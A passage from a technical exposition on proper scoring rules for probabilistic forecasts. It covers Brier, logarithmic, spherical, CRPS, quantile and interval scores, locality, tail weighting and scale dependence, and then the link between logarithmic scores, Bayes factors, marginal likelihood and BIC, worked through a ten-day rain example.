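Brier: (1 − pᵢ)² + the sum of pⱼ² over the other categories

spherical: 1 − pᵢ / √(p₁² + … + pₘ²).

With two categories, this Brier score is twice the yes-or-no version. For a density p, the sums become integrals, so the quadratic score is ∫p(x)² dx − 2p(y) and the spherical score is −p(y) / √(∫p(x)² dx).

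Statisticians use the logarithmic score more than any other because minimising it over a data set is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. Its main weakness is that it has no upper limit. If an event that the forecaster called impossible occurs, the penalty is infinite, and no later success can make up for it.

The Brier score is bounded and easy to compute by hand, but it penalizes errors at small probabilities very lightly. If an event has a chance of one in 1,000 and the forecaster says zero, her expected Brier score is only 0.000001 worse than if she had given the true probability. An insurer would want a heavier penalty for that mistake.

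The spherical score is also bounded, and it came from psychology. Multiplying all the pⱼ by the same number leaves it unchanged, so a modeller can compute it from relative weights that don't add up to 1. However, it penalises overconfidence less than underconfidence. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that, when two forecasts err by the same amount in opposite directions, the spherical score ranks the less uncertain one higher, the logarithmic score ranks the more uncertain one higher, and the Brier score ranks them equally. The table shows the spherical score beside the expected penalties already worked out for a true chance of rain of 0.7.

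| Stated probability | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.220 | 0.251 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.238 |
| 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.220 | 0.248 |

On the ten-day record, the spherical totals are 0.680 for A, 2.789 for B and 1.035 for C. Changing C's forecast of 0.98 to 0.999 would raise C's total only to 1.054.

### The CRPS and the energy score

Write F(x) for the forecast probability that the value is at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} for the number that is 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise. Then

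CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a closed form. With z = (y − μ)/σ, it is

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a forecaster expects a temperature of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and the thermometer reads 23. Then z = 1.5 and the CRPS is 1.99 degrees. The score is in the same units as the forecast, and for a single number it reduces to the absolute error. A forecaster who said "20" with no uncertainty would score 3, so an evaluator can compare the two directly.

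Meteorologists rely on the CRPS because it needs no density. They usually forecast with an ensemble, a set of model runs, and can compute the score directly from the runs. The CRPS also works for rainfall, which has a positive probability of being exactly zero.

The weakness of the CRPS is that its penalty grows only in proportion to the distance, even for outcomes the forecaster considered nearly impossible. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 30. The forecast with a standard deviation of 2 gave a value that high a chance of about one in 3.5 million, and its CRPS is 8.87. A forecast with the same mean and a standard deviation of 4 has a CRPS of 7.76, which is only slightly better. The logarithmic score separates the two forecasts much more, at 14.1 and 5.4.

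The energy score extends the CRPS to several quantities at once, such as the wind speeds at ten sites. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, ‖·‖ is straight-line distance and β is a number between 0 and 2, it is

E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β.

With one quantity and β = 1, the energy score is the CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel report that the energy score is not very sensitive to errors in the forecast correlations between quantities. The variogram score, which compares the observed differences between pairs of quantities with the differences the forecast implies, is more sensitive to these errors but is not strictly proper.

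### Scores for quantiles and intervals

Some forecasters give only a quantile, the value that the outcome will stay below with a stated probability α. If the forecaster states r, the quantile score is

(1{y ≤ r} − α)(r − y).

The quantile score penalizes a reported α-quantile r by α(y − r) if the outcome y is above r, and by (1 − α)(r − y) if it is below. For a 0.9 quantile, an outcome above r is therefore penalized nine times as much as an outcome the same distance below. The slope of the expected penalty in r is F(r) − α, where F is the cumulative distribution function the forecaster believes, so she does best by reporting the α-quantile of F. The score suits users who need a safety margin, but it ignores the rest of the distribution. Gneiting and Raftery show that the score stays proper if the same nondecreasing function transforms both r and y, so choosing a quantile still leaves a choice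 of rule.

A central 95% prediction interval runs from the 0.025 quantile l to the 0.975 quantile u. Its score adds the two quantile scores and rescales them. In general, with a stated coverage of 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l,

(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u,

and just u − l if the interval contains y. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40, so a miss by one unit costs as much as 40 units of extra width. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on financial portfolios, notes that the CRPS combines quantile performance at every level, whereas the interval score samples only two levels. Two forecasts with very different shapes between l and u therefore get the same interval score.

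Gneiting and Raftery tested the interval score on a simulated series whose uncertainty changes over time. If the current value is x, the next value is normal with mean x/2 and standard deviation |1 + x/2|. They issued 100,000 forecasts with each of three kinds of 95% interval. The true interval used the mean and standard deviation given the current value. The constant interval always used the long-run quantiles of the series. The narrowest interval had the smallest possible average width for 95% coverage.

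| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Constant | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

Coverage does not distinguish the three intervals, and choosing by width selects the wrong one. That interval is narrowest on average because it shrinks to a single point when the standard deviation reaches 7.36, which is when a user most needs a warning. The interval score ranks the true interval best, as a proper score should over so many forecasts.

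The published penalties seem to be doubled. For a normal forecast, the 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, and the formula above gives an expected penalty of 4.68 standard deviations, or 1.19 times the width. An average width of 4.00 therefore implies a penalty of 4.77, about half the published 9.55. Halving all three penalties does not change the ranking.

### Locality

One argument for the logarithmic score is that it is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to what turned out to be true. Bernardo argued in 1979 that only this probability should count in judging a scientist's conclusions. He also proved that the logarithmic score is the only smooth, proper local rule, apart from rescaling and adding a term that depends only on the outcome.

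To prove this for three or more categories, suppose the penalty is sᵢ(pᵢ) when category i occurs. A forecaster with beliefs q₁, …, qₘ minimises the sum of qᵢsᵢ(pᵢ), subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one category to another must not change the sum, so qᵢsᵢ′(pᵢ) is the same for every i. If the rule is proper, the minimum is at p = q, so q₁s₁′(q₁) = q₂s₂′(q₂). Hold q₁ fixed and vary q₂, letting the third category take up the difference. The left side doesn't change, so q₂s₂′(q₂) is a constant, −a. Therefore s₂(q₂) = −a ln q₂ plus a constant, and the same holds for the other categories.

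The argument fails when there are only two categories, because there is no third category whose probability can change to make up the difference. The probability of rain fixes the probability of no rain, so every rule for a yes-or-no event is local, including the Brier score. Locality is therefore no reason to prefer one rule in the ten-day table over another.

Suppose the categories are dry, light rain and heavy rain. Three forecasts each give dry a probability of 0.5, and the day is dry. The ranked probability score, the forerunner of the CRPS, adds the Brier scores for "dry" and for "at most light rain".

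| Dry, light, heavy | Logarithmic | Brier | Ranked probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The Brier score favours the middle forecast because it splits the remaining probability evenly between the two kinds of rain. This preference is hard to defend, since neither kind occurred. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues on similar grounds that an evaluator should ask for a rule that is local as well as proper.

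Since the late 1960s, meteorologists have argued that a score should give credit for probability placed on categories close to the one that occurred. Suppose two forecasts give dry weather the same probability, and the day is dry. The ranked probability score gives a lower penalty to the forecast that put more probability on light rain and less on heavy rain, because light rain is closer to dry. That difference matters to someone planning a picnic. The argument is weaker over a long record, because when it does rain, the logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster who often puts probability on the wrong kind of rain. The argument does not apply when the categories have no natural order, as with rival scientific hypotheses.

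Bernardo's result covers rules that use only the density at the outcome. Rules that also use the density's slope and curvature at that point are useful for comparing models with improper priors.

### Scores built from decisions

A forecast can also be judged by the decisions it leads to. As the umbrella example showed, scoring a forecast by the loss from the act that looks best under it gives a proper rule, whatever the list of acts and losses. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, point out that much of statistical decision theory can therefore be treated in terms of scoring rules. Several of the scores above can be derived this way.

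- A baker loses 1 on each unsold loaf and 3 on each loaf she could have sold but didn't bake. Her best order is the 0.75 quantile of demand, and her loss is four times the quantile score.
- A statistician must name one number and loses the squared error. Her best choice is the mean. For a yes-or-no event, the mean is the probability of the event and the loss is the Brier score.
- A gambler divides all her money among the possible outcomes at fixed odds and wants the highest expected logarithm of her wealth. Her best bet on each outcome is in proportion to its probability. Her loss, minus the logarithm of her final wealth, is the logarithmic score plus a term that depends only on the odds and the outcome.

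If the baker is the only user of the forecast, she has a good reason to score it with her own losses, although the resulting rule, like the umbrella rule, is not strictly proper. A weather service has many users with different losses, which it usually doesn't know.

Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, for yes-or-no events, a proper rule amounts to an assumption about those users. Suppose each user takes a precaution when the stated probability of rain is above her threshold c. Counting only avoidable losses, a needless precaution costs her c, and rain without the precaution costs her 1 − c. With these losses it is best for her to act exactly when the probability of rain exceeds c. Let w(c) be the weight of users with threshold c. Their combined loss from a forecast p is

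S(p, 1) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, over c from p to 1,

S(p, 0) = ∫ c w(c) dc, over c from 0 to p.

Users with thresholds above p lose on a wet day because they didn't act, and those with thresholds below p lose on a dry day. Under mild continuity conditions, every proper rule has this form, apart from an added term that depends only on the outcome.

If w(c) = 2 for every c, the integrals are (1 − p)² and p², which is the Brier score. If w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), the first integral is that of 1/c from p to 1, which is −ln p, and the second is −ln(1 − p), which gives the logarithmic score. This w is the same function as in the quick test for propriety. Gneiting and Raftery's 2005 report puts a minus sign in front of it, which would make the weights negative, but they must be positive to give the integrals above.

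The Brier score gives equal weight to all users, whatever the probability threshold c at which they act. The logarithmic score gives a user with a threshold of 0.01 about 25 times the weight of one with a threshold of 0.5. The spherical score gives the most weight to users with thresholds near 0.5. Its weight function, w(c) = (c² + (1 − c)²)^(−3/2), falls from 2.83 at 0.5 to 1 at thresholds of 0 and 1.

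The next table gives the total loss over the ten days for users with five different thresholds.

| Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 2.10 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.25 |

A's users lose no more than B's at any threshold, including those not in the table. Every proper rule therefore ranks A at least as high as B on this record, so the evaluator need not choose a rule to compare them. Users with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3 do better with C than with A, so a rule that puts enough weight there would rank C first. B's users do better than C's when their thresholds are between 0.86 and 0.98. If C had said 0.999 on day 6, that range would have extended to 0.999. Only the logarithmic ranking would have changed, because the logarithmic weights are very large near 0.999 and the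 Brier weights are not.

### Scores weighted towards extremes

Users of weather forecasts often care most about rare events such as heatwaves and floods, but scoring only the occasions on which an extreme event occurred destroys propriety. On the six wet days of the ten-day record, A's Brier total is 0.43 and C's is 0.06, and someone who says "certain rain" every day scores a perfect 0. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that this kind of selection is bound to discredit skilful forecasters when the events are hard to predict, so a forecaster can look good only by exaggerating.

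A proper alternative is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan introduced in 2011. It multiplies the integrand of the CRPS by a weight that depends on x. To concentrate on values above t, the evaluator integrates only from t upwards and includes every occasion, whether or not the value exceeded t. Suppose the record temperature is 40 degrees, and a forecaster believes that tomorrow's maximum is normal with mean 38 and standard deviation 2. If the record stands, her penalty is 0.014. If she had raised the mean to 40 to warn of a record, it would have been 0.234. *Beyond the record* (2026) applies this score to AI weather forecasts, with local records as the thresholds, and explains that days without a record must stay in the evaluation because they penalise this kind of exaggeration.

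Other recent work uses the score to compare AI weather models with conventional ones, which simulate atmospheric physics. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses it for heavy rain. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adapts it to models that forecast a single value, by removing the forecasts' biases before scoring them. The result measures how well a model could predict extremes after correction, which may be better than it predicts them without correction.

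A score that depends only on the forecast above the threshold t is the same for two forecasts that differ only below t, so it is proper but not strictly proper. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) restores strict propriety by adding the ordinary CRPS. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* describes a general method that moves any forecast probability lying outside the region of interest to a single point and then applies the original rule. Distributions that differ inside the region still get different expected penalties.

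The same method helps when the evaluator cannot observe every outcome. Taggart and colleagues consider forecasts of when a river will first reach flood level, made by a system that looks only 168 hours ahead. If no flood comes in that time, the evaluator knows only that the flood time is more than 168 hours. The evaluator can still use threshold-weighted versions of the CRPS and of the logarithmic, quantile and interval scores. No such score exists for a forecast of the mean flood time, because the mean depends on what happens after 168 hours.

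No weighting of a scoring rule can fully test a forecast's far tail. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a 2019 proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that, for any true distribution, one can find a forecast with a completely different tail whose expected score is arbitrarily close to the best possible.

### Scale dependence

An average over many occasions can also give some occasions more influence than others. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) shows that the CRPS gives more influence to less predictable quantities. Suppose two quantities have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and two forecasters both state them correctly. Forecaster F's only error is to miss the first mean by one standard deviation, and forecaster G's only error is to miss the second mean by half a standard deviation. The CRPS averaged over both quantities is expected to favor F, although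 F's error is larger relative to the standard deviation.

F's expected CRPS is 0.027 worse than a perfect forecast's and G's is 0.070 worse, so F ranks higher. On the expected logarithmic score, F is 0.5 worse than a perfect forecast and G is 0.125 worse, so G ranks higher. The rankings differ because the logarithmic score measures an error relative to the standard deviation, while the CRPS multiplies that relative error by the standard deviation.

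Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS that also measures errors relative to the forecast's spread. As a penalty, it is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

The scaled CRPS is proper, and an ensemble forecaster can compute it from the same averages as the CRPS. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends the idea of local scale invariance to forecasts of extremes.

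Sometimes an evaluator wants a score that depends on scale. Bolin and Wallin give the example of a model of the number of disease cases in each county. A scale-invariant score would remove the extra weight of the populous counties, so each person in a small county would count for more. Scale invariance also reduces robustness, so a few extreme observations can dominate the average score. King (2023), in *Choosing the right forecast*, a summary of this work for practitioners, notes that neither the scaled CRPS nor, in many cases, the logarithmic score is robust. Bolin and Wallin constructed a robust version of the scaled CRPS, but it is not strictly scale-invariant, and they conjecture that no scoring rule can have both properties.

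## Turning logarithmic scores into Bayes factors

A beats B by 1.67 on the ten-day Brier totals, but it isn't obvious whether that is a lot. A gap between two logarithmic totals is easier to interpret because it is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, which measures how far the record should move the odds between the two forecasters.

### From scores to odds

Let a₁, …, a₁₀ be the probabilities that A gave to what actually happened on each day, and b₁, …, b₁₀ the probabilities that B gave. As before, the first hypothesis is that A's probabilities are right and the second is that B's are, now for every day and given everything that happened earlier. By the multiplication rule, the probability of the whole record is a₁ × … × a₁₀ under the first hypothesis and b₁ × … × b₁₀ under the second. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two products, and its logarithm is a difference between two sums:

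ln(Bayes factor for A against B) = (ln a₁ + … + ln a₁₀) − (ln b₁ + … + ln b₁₀)

= (B's total logarithmic score) − (A's total logarithmic score).

The natural log of the Bayes factor for A over B is B's total score minus A's, in that order because the scores are penalties. Over the ten days, the product of the probabilities given to the outcomes is 0.05121 for A and 0.001194 for B, so the Bayes factor is 42.9. The total scores give the same answer, since 6.730 − 2.972 = 3.758 and e^3.758 = 42.9. The next table builds up the factor day by day, starting from even prior odds.

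| Day | Rain | Day's factor for A | Its logarithm | Bayes factor so far | Posterior probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8/0.6 = 1.333 | 0.288 | 1.33 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7/0.4 = 1.750 | 0.560 | 2.33 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7/0.6 = 1.167 | 0.154 | 2.72 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9/0.6 = 1.500 | 0.405 | 4.08 | 0.803 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8/0.4 = 2.000 | 0.693 | 8.17 | 0.891 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.6/0.4 = 1.500 | 0.405 | 12.25 | 0.925 |
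| 7 | 1 | 0.6/0.6 = 1.000 | 0 | 12.25 | 0.925 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.9/0.4 = 2.250 | 0.811 | 27.56 | 0.965 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.7/0.6 = 1.167 | 0.154 | 32.16 | 0.970 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.8/0.6 = 1.333 | 0.288 | 42.88 | 0.977 |

The posterior probability depends on the prior odds as well as the record. An evaluator who began with odds of 100 to 1 against A would end with a probability of 0.30 for A. The posterior also depends on which rivals are compared. If A, B and C each start with a probability of one third, the posterior probabilities are 0.851 for A, 0.129 for C and 0.020 for B. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, reports a long dispute over whether the Bayes factor measures support for a hypothesis. Lavine and Schervish argued in 1999 that it measures only how much the data change that support.

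The Brier score has no such interpretation. The identity works because e raised to minus the logarithmic score is a probability, and the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1. For a forecast of 0.5, e raised to minus the Brier score is 0.78 for either outcome, and these two values add up to 1.56. The factor e^1.67 = 5.3 from the Brier totals is therefore not a ratio of probabilities the forecasters gave to any event.

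### Weight of evidence

I. J. Good called the logarithm of the Bayes factor the "weight of evidence". His *Weight of Evidence* traces its practical use to Alan Turing's codebreaking in 1941. Turing called the Bayes factor "the factor" and named the unit for its base-10 logarithm the "ban", after Banbury, the town where a printer produced the sheets that the codebreakers filled in. A tenth of a ban, or deciban, corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 5/4, which Good thought was about the smallest change in odds that a person can perceive. The ten days give A a weight of evidence of 16.3 decibans over B. Weights of evidence add, so the final log-odds equal the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence.

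Turing also showed that the expected weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative. This expectation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so his result is equivalent to the propriety of the logarithmic score. If A's probabilities were correct, the expected weight of evidence against B over the ten days would be 1.60 in natural logarithms, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 5. The actual weight was more than twice as large, because the outcome fell on A's side of 0.5 every day.

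A weight of evidence can vary a great deal from one record to another. Turing found that if the weight is normally distributed when the hypothesis is true, its variance must be twice its mean, with both measured in natural logarithms. Good worked through a case with a mean of 16 decibans, which corresponds to a factor of 40. The factor then has about a one-in-six chance of falling below 2.5 and about the same chance of exceeding 600. In about one case in a thousand, the data favour the false hypothesis by a factor of more than 100.

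### Forecasters who have no model

Nothing in the derivation requires A or B to have a statistical model. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the Bayes factor therefore applies to forecasting rules of any kind. A could be a person who looks at the sky each morning, and B a rule of thumb. The evaluator needs only the probabilities they stated for the days in question, and not what they would have said if the weather had been different. Dawid draws a further conclusion, that a likelihood ratio has a use even for someone who believes neither hypothesis, because it is the difference between two forecasting scores. (It is also the money that a gambler would hold after starting with 1 and betting according to A's forecasts at odds set by B's.)

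If a forecaster uses information from outside the record, interpreting the scores in terms of posterior odds requires one more condition. Suppose A consults a barometer. Its readings are data too, so the ratio of the rain probabilities is the complete Bayes factor only if both hypotheses give the readings the same probability. The score difference itself doesn't depend on this condition.

### A model that learns its parameter

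Most statistical models don't supply forecasts until someone deals with their unknown parameters. Suppose that each day has the same chance of rain θ, independently of the others, and that θ is unknown. A Bayesian puts a prior density π(θ) on it. The marginal likelihood of the model is the probability of the record averaged over that prior:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ.

This doesn't look like a forecaster's score, because it treats the whole record at once. Dawid showed in 1984 that it is one. Write xᵗ for the first t outcomes. The marginal likelihood of the first t outcomes is

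P(xᵗ) = ∫ p(xₜ | θ, xᵗ⁻¹) p(xᵗ⁻¹ | θ) π(θ) dθ.

By Bayes' theorem, p(xᵗ⁻¹ | θ) π(θ) equals P(xᵗ⁻¹) times the posterior density of θ after t − 1 days. Substituting gives

P(xᵗ) = P(xᵗ⁻¹) × ∫ p(xₜ | θ, xᵗ⁻¹) π(θ | xᵗ⁻¹) dθ.

The integral is the forecast for day t after updating the prior on the first t − 1 days. Repeating this step for P(xᵗ⁻¹), back to the first day, turns the marginal likelihood into a product of one-step-ahead forecasts. The negative logarithm of this product is the total logarithmic score of those forecasts.

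With a uniform prior, the forecast of rain after s wet days out of k is (s + 1)/(k + 2). The ten-day record gives these forecasts:

| Day | Forecast of rain | Rain | Probability given to the outcome | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1.099 |
| 3 | 2/4 | 1 | 2/4 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 1 | 3/5 | 0.511 |
| 5 | 4/6 | 0 | 2/6 | 1.099 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 0.847 |
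| 7 | 4/8 | 1 | 4/8 | 0.693 |
| 8 | 5/9 | 0 | 4/9 | 0.811 |
| 9 | 5/10 | 1 | 5/10 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 6/11 | 1 | 6/11 | 0.606 |

The learning model's probabilities for the observed outcomes multiply to 1/2310, so its logarithmic scores add up to ln 2310 = 7.745. Integrating θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴ from 0 to 1 also gives 1/2310. B's total is 6.730, which is lower by 1.015, so the Bayes factor for B's fixed 0.6 over the learning model is e^1.015 = 2.76.

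The order of the days doesn't affect this total. If the six wet days had come first, the forecasts would have been different, but their product would still have been 1/2310. Other scores lack this property. The learning model's Brier total, for example, is 2.891 in the actual order and 2.777 with the wet days first. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, call a score coherent if the order and grouping of the data never affect the total. They proved that, for Bayesian forecasts of data whose order carries no information, the marginal likelihood is the only coherent score.

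### Paying for complexity

B's constant 0.6 is the best constant forecast in hindsight, since six of the ten days were wet. The learning model includes that forecast as a special case but scores 1.015 worse, because it had to estimate θ from the data. Its forecasts miss the best value by more early in the record, when it has little data. If θ is fixed, the expected loss from not knowing it on day t is about 1/(2t), so the total grows like ½ ln n. For records with exactly 60% wet days, the total loss is 1.01 after 10 days, 2.10 after 100 and 3.25 after 1,000.

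The evaluator therefore doesn't need to add a penalty for the number of parameters. Consider a richer model in which the chance of rain after a wet day may differ from the chance after a dry day. Give each of the two chances a uniform prior and the first day a chance of ½. Two of the five days that followed a wet day were wet, and so were three of the four that followed a dry day. The best-fitting values, 2/5 and 3/4, give the record a probability of 0.00182, against 0.00119 for the best constant. But the richer model's one-step-ahead forecasts multiply to 1/2400, slightly less than the 1/2310 for the model with one unknown constant chance. Having to learn two parameters lowered the richer model's logarithmic score by 1.48 (in natural logs) relative to its best-fitting values, and its better fit did not quite make up for the loss from the additional parameter.

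A model that is too simple is also penalised. If B had forecast 0.3 every day, B's total would have been 8.651, and the Bayes factor would have been 2.47 in favour of the learning model. An error in a fixed forecast adds the same average loss every day, whereas the total extra loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of days. Over a long record, the learning model therefore scores better unless the fixed forecast is exactly right.

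Mattei distinguishes this effect from another way Bayesians often favor simplicity, which is to give simpler models higher prior probabilities. Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch called that preference the simplicity postulate. It affects only the prior odds, so an evaluator can reject it without changing the marginal likelihoods.

### Plug-in forecasts

Integrating over a posterior can be difficult, so Dawid also considered a simpler method, the plug-in forecast. Each day the forecaster estimates the parameter from the earlier days' data, usually by maximum likelihood, and forecasts as if the estimate were true.

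In the rain example, the method fails on the second day. After one wet day the maximum likelihood estimate of θ is 1, so when day 2 is dry, the penalty is infinite. An infinite penalty occurs in every record that contains both wet and dry days, because the first day that differs from all earlier days has an estimated probability of zero.

Grünwald and de Rooij, in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, avoid the problem by starting the average with an invented outcome x₀ that counts as n₀ observations. After k days with s wet ones, the estimate is (n₀x₀ + s)/(n₀ + k). With x₀ = ½ and n₀ = 2, this is (s + 1)/(k + 2), the Bayesian forecast with a uniform prior. With n₀ = 1, the total penalty is 8.133 instead of 7.745. The invented data act as a prior, so the plug-in method still needs one.

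For other models, plug-in and Bayesian forecasts remain different. Dawid's theory covers the case in which the model is true. He calls a forecasting method prequentially efficient if, for almost all parameter values, no other method can beat its total logarithmic score by an amount that grows without limit. Bayesian forecasts are efficient if the prior density is positive everywhere, and plug-in forecasts are efficient if they use a good enough estimator. *On efficient probability forecasting systems* (Skouras and Dawid, 1999) develops this theory for plug-in forecasts.

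When the model is false, the two methods can drift apart. Grünwald and de Rooij measured the cost of learning as the expected total penalty minus that of the best fixed parameter value. They considered one-parameter models such as the Poisson distribution for counts. After i observations the estimated mean has variance v/i, where v is the variance of the data. An error in the mean costs its square divided by 2m, where m is the variance that the best-fitting member of the model implies. Adding v/(2mi) over the record gives a cost of about

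½ (v/m) ln n.

The Bayesian forecasts score about ½ ln n worse than the model's best-fitting parameter value, whether or not the model is true. Suppose that daily counts of lightning strikes have a variance three times their mean, while a Poisson model assumes the two are equal. After 1,000 days, the plug-in forecasts score worse than the Bayesian ones by ln 1000, apart from a bounded term. Someone who used the plug-in score in place of the log marginal likelihood would understate the evidence for the model by a factor of roughly a thousand. When the data vary less than the model assumes, the plug-in forecasts score better than the Bayesian ones.

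Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010), in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, proved that a better estimator doesn't solve the problem as long as each forecast is a member of the model. Among commonly used models, the yes-or-no model is the only exception, because it contains every distribution on two outcomes. A Bayesian forecast for normal data with known variance is nearly a plug-in forecast, but slightly wider to allow for uncertainty about the mean. Grünwald and Kotłowski found that a similar slight change to the maximum likelihood forecast restores the ½ ln n cost, and the changed forecast is usually just as easy to compute.

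### The BIC approximation

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the integral with a formula. For a model with d parameters and n observations, its penalty, on the scale used here, is

(logarithmic score of the best-fitting parameter values) + (d/2) ln n.

For the learning model, the formula gives 6.730 + ½ ln 10 = 7.881, compared with the exact value of 7.745. The implied Bayes factor in favour of B is 3.16, compared with the exact value of 2.76.

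Gneiting and Raftery justify using BIC to compare forecasting rules by calling the BIC score "asymptotically equivalent" to the log marginal likelihood, meaning that the ratio of the two tends to 1. This condition is too weak to justify that use. The next table shows three totals for records with 60% wet days: the score of the best constant with no complexity penalty, the exact marginal likelihood, and BIC.

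| Days | No penalty | Exact | BIC | No penalty ÷ exact | BIC ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.730 | 7.745 | 7.881 | 0.869 | 1.018 |
| 100 | 67.301 | 69.406 | 69.604 | 0.970 | 1.003 |
| 1,000 | 673.012 | 676.261 | 676.466 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

Both ratios tend to 1. Total scores grow in proportion to n, so the ratio would tend to 1 with any penalty that grows more slowly than n, or with no penalty. Yet after 1,000 days, leaving out the penalty would make the Bayes factor wrong by a factor of 26. A Bayes factor depends on the difference between two total scores, so an approximation to a total is good only if it is close to the exact total in absolute terms.

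Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, give the expansion that is needed. If the true distribution belongs to both models, with d₁ and d₂ parameters, then

ln(Bayes factor for model 1 against model 2) = ½ (d₂ − d₁) ln(n/2πe) + ln(ρ₁/ρ₂) + V.

Here ρ is the prior density at the true parameter value, divided by the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about the parameter. V is a random term that stays bounded and averages zero in the long run. For a model with no parameters, ρ is 1.

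Let model 1 be B's fixed 0.6 and model 2 the learning model, and suppose the true chance is 0.6. The Fisher information is 1/(0.6 × 0.4) = 4.17, so ρ₂ is 1/√4.17 = 0.49. When exactly 60% of the days are wet, V is close to ½. The formula then gives ½ ln n − 0.205, which is 0.946 for 10 days (the exact value is 1.015), 2.097 for 100 days (exact 2.105) and 3.248 for 1,000 days (exact 3.249).

BIC keeps only the ½ ln n. Its error in this example approaches 0.205, a factor of 1.23 in the Bayes factor, and never disappears. The error also depends on the prior, which BIC ignores. A forecaster who was sure beforehand that θ lay between 0.5 and 0.7, and spread the prior evenly over that range, would have a prior density of 5 at 0.6 instead of 1. Over a long record, that model's marginal likelihood is about five times as large as the original's. BIC gives the two models the same score, so it can't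 be accurate for both. It identifies the leading term, which is enough to choose the smaller of two true models in the long run. When the models have the same number of parameters, the leading term vanishes and the prior term matters as much as anything else. (If a prior has infinite total mass, the scale of ρ is arbitrary.)

### When neither model is true

The statement that A has a posterior probability of 0.977 assumes that either A's probabilities or B's are correct. Usually neither forecaster is exactly right, and Dawid and Musio give the long-run behaviour for this case too. Let K₁ and K₂ be the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergences from the true distribution to any member of each model. For independent observations from the same distribution, the log Bayes factor for model 1 is about n(K₂ − K₁), with random variation of order √n. The Bayes factor therefore grows or shrinks exponentially,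 in favour of whichever model is closer to the true distribution. *A Short Note on Almost Sure Convergence of Bayes Factors* (2017) extends the result to a countable list of models, and the review *Bayes factor consistency* (2016) describes choosing the closest model as a pragmatic form of consistency.

In the earlier example, two forecasters always said 0.001 and 0.12 when the true chance of rain was 0.05. Their logarithmic divergences differ by 0.119, so the log Bayes factor moves towards the second forecaster by that much a day on average. Over 100 days there is a 12% chance that the record favours the first forecaster, which happens if at most two days are wet. Over 1,000 days the chance is less than one in a thousand. As the record grows, the posterior probability of the second forecaster approaches 1, although she overstates the chance of rain by more than a factor of two. She is closer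 to the true chance as measured by the logarithmic score, but the first forecaster is closer as measured by the Brier score.

The result is worse when the two forecasters are equally far from the truth. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.5, and one forecaster always says 0.4 while the other always says 0.6. The log Bayes factor has an average daily change of zero, but it moves up or down by 0.405 each day, and these moves accumulate. After 1,000 days, there is about a 59% chance that the Bayes factor favors one of the forecasters by more than 1,000 to 1. Mattei warns about this kind of overconfidence, in which a model's posterior probability approaches 1 even though the model doesn't stand out. He suggests reading a posterior probability as the probability that a model is the most useful one on the list. Even that reading overstates the evidence here, because the two forecasters are equally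 useful.

### Cross-validation

Many statisticians who distrust marginal likelihoods use cross-validation instead. They fit a model to part of the data, score its forecasts of the rest, and average the scores over different splits. The two methods are more closely related than they appear.

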